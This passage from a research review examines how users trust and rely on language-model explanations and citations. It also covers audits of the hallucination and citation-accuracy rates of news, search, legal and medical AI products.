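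The 27% is very uncertain. Its standard error of 0.14 is about what one would expect from roughly ten deferrals, and three out of 11 would give 0.273. After correction for multiple comparisons, the drop in CDL was statistically significant only when the team removed information from the cases, not under normal conditions (p = 0.162). With information removed, DIU reached its highest value, 0.852, but only 39% of the decisions were correct, so deferrals can be informative, just as traces can be complete, even when many decisions are wrong.

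The templates are still useful to a reviewer. A message that a file is 11% complete and needs to reach 15% is specific, and it is faithful because that rule made the decision. A bank could use such rules wherever the criteria are clear. In this experiment, the rules decided about a third of the cases. The model's own explanations for the rest would still need testing.

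## User studies of trust and reliance

A faithful explanation may still not help its reader tell a right answer from a wrong one, so researchers have to test explanations on users. Some ask users how much they trust a system, and others record which answers users accept. The two methods often give different results.

### How a trust questionnaire is built

Nobody can observe trust directly, so psychologists infer it from people's answers to several related statements. *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) introduces a scale of this kind, the Trust-In-LLMs Index (TILLMI). It began as eight statements, which respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four concern affective trust, a feeling of closeness or emotional security, and four concern cognitive trust, a judgement that the system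 is competent and reliable. The distinction comes from McAllister's research on trust between people at work.

The team first had GPT-4 fill in the questionnaire 800 times to look for badly designed items. They then surveyed 1,000 people in the United States and worked out the scale's structure from those who had used a language model, 521 in all. For this they used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why some answers rise and fall together. With two factors, the answer to item *i* is modelled as

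$$x_i = \lambda_{i1}F_1 + \lambda_{i2}F_2 + \varepsilon_i$$

where $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the two kinds of trust, the loadings λ show how strongly the item depends on each, and ε is everything else. A clean item has a high loading on only one factor. Item 5 had loadings of 0.40 and 0.43, so it could not help to separate the two. The team dropped it and item 1, then tested the six-item version on respondents they had held back. The two-factor model fitted these answers very well (a comparative fit index of 0.995, where 1 is the best possible).

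The two-factor model's good fit doesn't establish that affective and cognitive trust in language models are separate. Two statistical criteria favoured a single factor and another favoured two, and De Duro and colleagues chose two partly because the theory predicted them. In the eight-item version, the factors correlated at 0.77, so they shared about 60% of their variance. A firm that reported separate scores for affective and cognitive trust would largely be reporting the same information in both.

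One of the remaining items, "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine", is also odd. Agreeing with it raises the trust score, even though a person who always keeps the last word may be relying on the system very cautiously. De Duro and colleagues suspect that many respondents reacted only to the opening words. The item had the highest loading on its factor (0.76), so the problem would not have shown up in the statistics alone.

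To check the scale's validity, the team compared trust scores with personality traits. People who were more open to experience, extraverted or cognitively flexible trusted language models more, and more neurotic people trusted them less. These results make it more plausible that the scale measures an attitude. But the scale does not account for whether the system's answers are right, so someone who trusts a good system for good reasons could get the same score as someone who believes whatever it writes.

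### What people say about their own trust

Questionnaire scores predict behaviour to some extent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed the AI's advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation. Reported reliance tended to be higher among participants who used the AI's explanations and lower among those who used the underlying evidence. A firm that got its staff to examine evidence more often might therefore see its trust scores fall, although these are only correlations.

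Open-ended questions can bring out reasons that a rating leaves out. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025), 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, described their experiences with ChatGPT and its hallucinations (plausible but false statements). Of the 187 who used such systems, 49% reported that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% that it had fallen slightly and 31% that it had fallen a lot. Some (11%) said they consciously adjusted their trust to the situation. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put the figure at 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. The other five participants never used language models, some because of mistrust, and an experiment that records which answers people accept would not include such people.

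Self-reports are much weaker evidence of what people do. In the same survey, 38% said they always verified ChatGPT's output, but some of them also admitted accepting its summaries uncritically. The survey also partly produced the attitudes it recorded, because other respondents lost trust only when they saw its example of a hallucination.

Click records suggest that people check AI answers less often than they report. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults four tasks in which the AI's answer linked to sources. Only 45 (15%) opened a source in all four tasks, and 189 (61%) never opened any. The tasks had no consequences for the participants, who might check more carefully at work. Even so, a bank should not treat "I always verify" on a staff survey as proof of human oversight.

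### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) stress that people can rely on advice without trusting its source. For example, a customer may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 correct and 20 wrong. Two groups of users see the same answers through different interfaces.

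| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 76 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Share of all answers accepted | 94% | 78% |
| Over-reliance | 90% | 30% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 10% |
| Right decisions to accept or reject | 78 | 86 |

Users of system A follow more advice than users of system B, but they accept wrong answers almost as readily as correct ones. They make 22 wrong decisions, while B's users make 14. A firm that tracked only acceptance would still choose A. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow advice from how well they judge whether it is good.

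The best interface also depends on how accurate the assistant is. If a share *q* of its answers is correct and users keep accepting at the same rates, B leads to more right decisions when

$$0.90q + 0.70(1-q) > 0.95q + 0.10(1-q)$$

which holds as long as *q* is below about 0.92. With a more accurate assistant, A's users would make fewer mistakes overall because there would be few wrong answers left to accept. They would still miss nine out of ten of those, which may be unacceptable if one missed error costs a bank more than a hundred unnecessary checks.

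### The two ratios for appropriate reliance

Acceptance rates don't show whether the advice made any difference. A user who already knows the answer will accept correct advice without relying on it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer a question alone, then see the AI's answer and then give a final answer. They leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

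$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after correct advice}}{\text{wrong first answers followed by correct advice}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{right first answers followed by wrong advice}}$$

RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance. Both equal 1 if people always switch to the AI's advice when it is right and their first answer was wrong, and always keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong.

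To apply these measures to the example, suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers and users always accept advice that matches their own answer. Before seeing the advice, both groups are right on 50 of the 80 questions that the AI gets right, and on 15 of the 20 that it gets wrong. Users of A then switch to the AI's correct answer in 26 of the 30 cases where their own was wrong, a RAIR of 0.87. When they are right and the AI is wrong, they keep their answer in only 2 of 15 cases, an RSR of 0.13. Users of B switch to the correct answer in 22 of 30 cases (0.73) and keep their own in 14 of 15 (0.93).

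Different behaviour could produce the same acceptance rate. If A's users had known 76 of the 80 answers beforehand and rejected the AI's advice on the other four, they would also have accepted 76 correct answers, but their RAIR would be 0.

Calculating the ratios requires participants to write down their own answer before reading the system's, which few employees do. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, adopted this two-step procedure partly to get participants to engage with the questions, because showing the advice immediately can lead to artificially high over-reliance. The procedure could therefore underestimate over-reliance in offices where staff see the system's answer immediately.

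### Explanations increase acceptance of right and wrong answers

Schemmer and colleagues tested the effect of explanations on 200 people. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), explanations changed how people responded to correct advice (RAIR) but had no significant effect on how well they resisted wrong advice (RSR).

Kim and colleagues found something similar with text from modern chatbots. Their participants answered difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta was right half the time. It gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. The table shows the percentage of participants' final answers that matched Theta's.

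| Format | Theta correct | Theta wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 78.2 | −11.0 |
| With explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | −4.6 |
| With sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | +5.2 |
| With both | 79.9 | 76.9 | +3.0 |

The differences are negative because the team chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both correct and wrong answers. It also made people less curious. When Theta was wrong, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time if it gave only an answer, and 28% of the time if it added an explanation.

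Some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, or about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Only three explanations contained contradictions, so the particular questions may account for some of the difference. If the effect is real, making a system's explanations more consistent without making its answers more accurate would make its errors harder to notice.

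More recent evidence also suggests that explanations mainly increase acceptance of advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that was not significant. Appropriate reliance can rise overall because people follow more advice and most of it is correct.

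### Which kinds of explanation create false trust

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation on exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants had finished high school but were unlikely to be able to solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Each of the five conditions had 25 participants.

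Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}$$

In the earlier example, false trust is 18/94 (19%) for interface A and 6/78 (8%) for B. If half of the assistant's answers were wrong and users accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, these figures would rise to 49% and 25%. False trust therefore depends on the system's accuracy as well as on users' behaviour, so it cannot be used on its own to compare users of systems that differ in accuracy. The table gives all results in percent.

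| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 47.3 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 |
| Model's full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 |

Palod and colleagues overstate these results in their summary. False trust was highest when participants saw no explanation, yet the summary says that reasoning and one-sided arguments increase it. Palod and colleagues attribute the high false trust without an explanation to participants' limited knowledge, but that was much the same in every condition. The gap between accepting correct and wrong answers was 21 points both with the full reasoning and with arguments for and against, compared with 6 for the answer alone, although they conclude that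 only arguments for and against help people tell correct answers from wrong ones.

Participants accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against, and the idea is worth testing in a larger trial. But each condition had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so chance alone could produce a difference of up to 14 points between two conditions. The largest observed difference was 11 points, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons.

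The helpfulness ratings show that readers can tell little about an explanation's faithfulness. Participants rated 83% of the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model wrote those arguments afterwards. They gave that rating to only 57% of the full reasoning texts, which at least came from the model that produced the answer. When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. A firm that chose explanations by user ratings could therefore end up with the most persuasive ones.

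### Warnings, highlighting and hints

Bo and colleagues tested three interventions designed to make users more careful. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw the plain advice. The other groups saw advice with a disclaimer about relying on it, advice with high-uncertainty words highlighted, or guidance that didn't state the answer.

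The interventions reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, because participants also followed less of the good advice. In the earlier example, if a warning led users of interface A to accept only 60 correct and 10 wrong answers, over-reliance would fall from 90% to 50%, but right decisions would also fall from 78 to 70. Reporting only the drop in over-reliance would make the warning look like a success.

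The disclaimer improved appropriate reliance on the logic questions but not on the bean estimates. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and worsened participants' opinion of the advice. Leaving out the answer helped people keep their own judgement when it was better, but they needed significantly more time. The study used only two questions of each type, so the results may depend on those particular questions.

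In some conditions, participants' confidence rose more after they made the wrong choice between their own answer and the AI's than after they made the right one, so confidence is a poor guide to which decisions need checking.

### Do citations make people more careful?

In the citation experiment by Ding and colleagues, 303 participants each asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The mean rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so adding four more citations to the first made almost no difference.

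The finding that even random citations raise trust is weakly supported. In the regression, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones scored 0.27 points lower, so random citations raised trust by about 0.13 points over no citations. Judging from the number and spread of the ratings, the standard error of this gain is roughly 0.11, even before accounting for each person having given ten ratings. Random citations may have raised trust slightly or not at all.

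Citations overall raised trust in one experiment, which did not record whether the answers were correct. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources without an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and increased agreement with correct ones by 6. Citations therefore seem to have helped people judge answers in Kim and colleagues' study, but only to have made answers more convincing in the other. Differences in the task, in how much people checked or in what the researchers measured could explain the different results.

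The tasks gave citations different chances to be useful. Kim and colleagues set questions with known answers and supplied real, relevant and mostly accurate sources. Ding and colleagues let people ask anything, and many of their participants saw links from other people's questions, which could not have helped them. Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources might do harm by making a response look more trustworthy. Neither team varied the task, so its effect is plausible but untested.

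Checking sources explains part of their benefit. Ding and colleagues counted a citation as checked if the participant moved the mouse over it, which revealed only the web address. Participants checked citations in 9.8% of the answers that had them. Checked answers with random citations had a mean trust rating of 7.55, no higher than the rating for answers without citations. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants opened at least one source in 26% of cases. When Theta was wrong, they answered correctly in 37.0% of the cases where they opened a source and 24.2% of those where they didn't, compared with 19.5% when no sources were provided.

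Sources raised accuracy on these questions by about 8 points overall. A little over half of that gain came from the quarter of cases in which participants opened a source. The rest came from cases in which they opened none, where their advantage over participants without sources was small enough to be chance. People who open sources may also be more careful to begin with. An experiment that randomly required some participants to open a source could separate the effect of reading it from the effect of being careful.

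The choice of outcome measure best explains why the two studies' findings differ. Kim and colleagues' study shows this because it collected both ratings and behaviour from the same people. When Theta was wrong, adding sources to a bare answer raised participants' rating of its justification from 2.81 to 3.90 on a seven-point scale, and their confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43. Yet agreement with the wrong answer fell from 78.2% to 68.2%. From the ratings alone, Kim and colleagues would have concluded, much as Ding and colleagues did, that sources make people think better of an answer whether or not the answer merits it. The two studies are compatible, because people can rate answers with sources more highly and still reject more of the wrong ones.

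Trust can also fall without any change in behaviour. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that splits an answer into single claims, matches them with evidence in scientific papers and marks unsupported claims. Twenty-six NASA researchers edited AI-written drafts with this interface and with one that had ordinary source links. Their trust in the model was 3.68 out of 7 with the detailed evidence and 4.22 with ordinary links, but they kept about the same amount of the AI's text with both (0.75 and 0.73 on a scale where 1 means no edits). Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to limited time and the mental effort of checking. The edit score does not show whether the changes improved the drafts, so the participants' reliance on the AI's text may have been excessive or appropriate.

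High citation precision does not show that a compliance department's staff will notice a wrong answer. They may never open the cited clause, or may open it and keep the draft answer anyway. A useful trial would give staff answers to real questions, some deliberately wrong, with relevant, irrelevant or no citations. It would record each person's trust rating, the sources they opened and their final decision.

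The design that works best in such a trial may not be the best in daily use. In Kim and colleagues' data, participants were most accurate with sources alone when Theta was wrong (31.8%), and with sources plus an explanation when it was right (79.9%). If these rates held, sources alone would lead to more correct answers only if the assistant were right less than 57% of the time. Theta and the model in Palod and colleagues' study were each right half the time. People may also open fewer sources when a system is almost always right, so the trial should include a version in which errors are as rare as they are in daily use.

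## Audits of systems in use

A firm can't learn from benchmarks how rare errors are in daily use, because benchmarks usually test a model, while staff use a product built around one. *Sources of Truth* (2026) stresses this difference in an audit of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview, which use additional systems to retrieve and select sources. In June and July 2026, seven annotators put mental health questions to these products in seven languages, five times under each condition, and recorded every source cited. They did not measure whether the sources supported the answers. Several older audits did check the answers, but companies have since updated the products, so the error rates they found are now mostly of historical interest.

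### News assistants

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) documents its methods unusually well. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. They chose 30 questions from real audience searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants these questions in May and June 2025. Then 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

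The unit of analysis was the whole answer. An answer counted as having a significant issue if it had a serious problem with accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising or the separation of fact from opinion.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

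Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 34%. Gemini's sourcing accounts for most of the gap, since all four assistants had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of answers. Sourcing issues also included answers with no source, so 31% is not the rate of false citations.

Some errors concerned the law. Perplexity wrote that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, which the law does not regulate. Gemini wrote that buying disposable vapes would become illegal in Britain, but the new law banned selling and supplying them, not buying them.

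The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier, and its share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in that test to 37% in the second. The drop is probably too large to be chance, but the conditions also changed. The second test had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants, and it used free versions of the assistants, while the first used mostly paid ones. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 results.

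More recent tests suggest that chatbots are better at resisting well-known falsehoods than at keeping up with rules. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. Huo (2026) reported in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that AI summaries above search results did worse.

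For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as applying everywhere. A bank is more likely to encounter these errors than questions about propaganda.

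The consumer organisation Which? found a compliance failure when it asked ChatGPT how to invest an annual allowance of £25,000 in an ISA, a British tax-free savings account. The allowance was £20,000, but ChatGPT didn't correct the figure and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax authority's rules.

### Search and deep research products

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used smaller units of analysis, the statement and the citation. Of its 303 questions, 168 were on contested public issues and 135 came from specialists in fields such as medicine and meteorology. Browser scripts entered each question into nine public search and deep research products, producing 2,727 answers. The results date from August 2025.

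GPT-5 split the answers into statements and judged whether each source a product listed supported each statement. If *C* is the set of statement–source pairs that the product cited, and *F* the set in which the source supports the statement, then

$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{|C \cap F|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{citation thoroughness} = \frac{|C \cap F|}{|F|}$$

In the paper's example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, so its accuracy is 4/7, or 0.57. There are ten possible pairings of a statement with a source that supports it, and the answer cites four of them, so its thoroughness is 4/10, or 0.40. Low thoroughness is not always a fault. If ten sources confirm the same deadline, an answer that cites one of them has a thoroughness of only 0.10, although a reviewer may need only one source.

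| Product | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements without support in any listed source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| You.com deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 40% to 80% for citation accuracy, which Rasheed and colleagues repeat, but GPT-5 web search falls outside it. The text also gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3%, while the results table gives 50.3%.

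Other figures are also hard to reconcile. Perplexity's answers averaged about 30 statements and six citations, so 58% accuracy means three or four accurate citations per answer. But only about seven statements per answer counted as relevant, and if 97.5% of these had no support, the average answer had about 0.2 supported relevant statements. Nearly all the accurate citations would then have to belong to irrelevant statements, which are supposed to be mostly introductions and closing remarks. For GPT-5 deep research, four of the percentages are exactly 87.5 or 12.5, which is odd for averages over hundreds of answers. These results need checking before anyone uses them to choose a product.

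The judge is another source of uncertainty, because its labels correlated with human labels at only 0.62 on 100 decisions about whether a source supported a statement. The team also could not retrieve about 15% of the linked pages, so a statement whose only support was behind a paywall would probably count as unsupported.

The six products in the table gave only one side in 55% to 95% of their answers to the contested questions, many of which were leading, such as one about why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels. An employee who asks why a practice is allowed could likewise get only the arguments in its favour, each with an accurate citation.

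### Legal research tools and medical answers

Providers of legal research tools have promised to avoid or eliminate hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and their Stanford colleagues tested three such tools: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They registered their study plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose favourable questions or definitions afterwards. Each tool hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries, less often than GPT-4.

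Later papers often compare these figures with a rate of at least 58% for general chatbots. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), the 58% comes from a separate study, which asked about federal court cases. The difference therefore does not measure the benefit of a specialised tool.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which newer models did not consistently hallucinate fewer citations. GPT-5.1 hallucinated citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

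*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SourceCheckup, a program that evaluated five leading models on 1,200 generated questions and checked more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 was the judge and agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. Patients did not ask the questions, so this evaluation is closer to a laboratory benchmark than the news audit is.

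*When fluency outpaces provenance* summarizes SourceCheckup's finding that valid links did not guarantee fully supported answers, even when the model could retrieve sources. The paper adds that a source can support a claim and still be unsuitable for the reader. For example, a guideline for adults may support a statement about a dose but not suit a parent asking about a child.

### Invented cases in court filings

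In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that by October 2026 a public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) attributes most reported incidents to consumer chatbots. But in October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

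Looking up the cases in a legal database before filing the brief would have exposed the invented decisions in *Mata*. An overlap score would probably have missed them, because case names make up little of a brief and the rest can read like a genuine one. A complete log of prompts and outputs would not have flagged them either, although it could have shown afterwards that nobody had opened the cases.

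Evaluators also need to check the support for propositions like those from Westlaw. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls invented cases the simplest failure and argues that evaluators must also ask whether an authority supports the proposition for the relevant jurisdiction, date and stage of proceedings.

| Error | Looking up the source | Checking support | Other useful check |
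|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Catches it | Has no text to check | None needed |
| Real case that doesn't support the claim | Passes it | Usually catches it | Reading the case |
| Supporting case that a higher court has overturned | Passes it | Passes it | Checking the case's current status |
| Altered quotation with the same meaning | Passes it | Probably passes it | Searching the source for the exact words |

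In an example of the last error from the news audit, Perplexity quoted a union leader as complaining of "drastic pay reductions" when the cited BBC article had "savage pay cuts". Exact word matching is a good test for quotations because they should reproduce the original words.

*GANDR* (2026) tested an automatic support check on legal answers. Two annotators with legal training labelled 148 individual assertions without seeing the tool's verdicts. The tool flagged 87.5% of the assertions they considered problematic, and 80.2% of its flags were justified. If a filing had ten bad assertions and the tool had an independent 87.5% chance of catching each one, it would catch all ten only 26% of the time. The real detection rate may be lower, because the test could not count claims that the tool dropped when splitting up the answer. Statements such as "no court has ruled on this" are also hard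 to check, since there may be no source to cite.

The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. A firm that only looked up its citations would confirm that the authorities exist, but not that they are accurate.

### Comparing error rates

The error rate for whole answers is usually higher than the rate for single statements, because a long answer has more chances to go wrong. If every answer contained 12 statements, each with an independent 5% chance of a serious error, 46% of answers would have at least one. The news audit's 45% is therefore compatible with most statements being right, and it can't be compared directly with the statement or citation rates in DeepTRACE.

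DeepTRACE found that 21% to 69% of the six products' citations did not support their statement. Goo and colleagues also measured the share of unsupported citations, but in a laboratory study of AI research assistants, where their five checkers judged 3% to 18% unsupported. The public products may have been worse, perhaps because they searched the open web rather than scientific papers. But Goo and colleagues got a sixfold difference just by changing the checker, so much of the gap between the two studies could also come from their checkers.

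For legal questions, the closest comparison is between rates for whole answers. The Stanford audit's range of 17% to 33% overlaps with that of the AI Act challenge, where systems failed at least one criterion on 10% to 37% of direct questions. This overlap is weak evidence about progress since 2024, because an answer could fail the challenge by omitting something without stating anything false.

### Real products, moving targets

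Audits of products can find faults that a model benchmark would miss, such as a link to the wrong page or a list of sources that the answer never cites. They can also use questions people really ask. But even the news audit changed the usual conditions, because the broadcasters added a request to use their own sources where possible, and those that normally block AI assistants from their websites lifted the blocks during the test.

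The correct answer may also be uncertain. The question about deaths in the 2025 Myanmar earthquake had one of the highest rates of significant issues. But the toll had changed over time, so the journalists had to grade each answer by the facts on the day the assistant wrote it. Broadcasters also have an interest in how AI companies treat their work. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism between companies but could not remove any general dislike of AI answers. Project teams rechecked the significant issues that journalists had flagged, which could catch false alarms but not errors the journalists had missed.

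Human grading is slow at this level of detail. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) had two annotators examine 20 research runs, which contained about 8,800 actions and claims. Each pass took 25 to 50 hours, and agreement was high (κ = 0.83). At that speed, one person would need 220 to 440 hours to make the roughly 80,000 support decisions in DeepTRACE. The work would probably take longer, because each decision may require reading a whole web page.

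Auditors also cannot stop a product from changing. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a study of medical references, lists rapid version updates and hidden system prompts among its limitations and notes that nobody can exactly reproduce the references it tested. Repeating questions daily, as Full Fact's benchmark does, at least shows how much the answers vary. A firm that runs its own system can record the version behind each answer and repeat a fixed set of questions after every update.

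None of these audits measured what happened to people who relied on a wrong answer. The news audit counted an inaccuracy as "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader, whether or not it had misled anyone. The court tracker, by contrast, records errors that reached a court but not how many filings used AI without incident. A bank could combine both kinds of evidence by grading a random sample of its letters and following up the resulting complaints and corrections.
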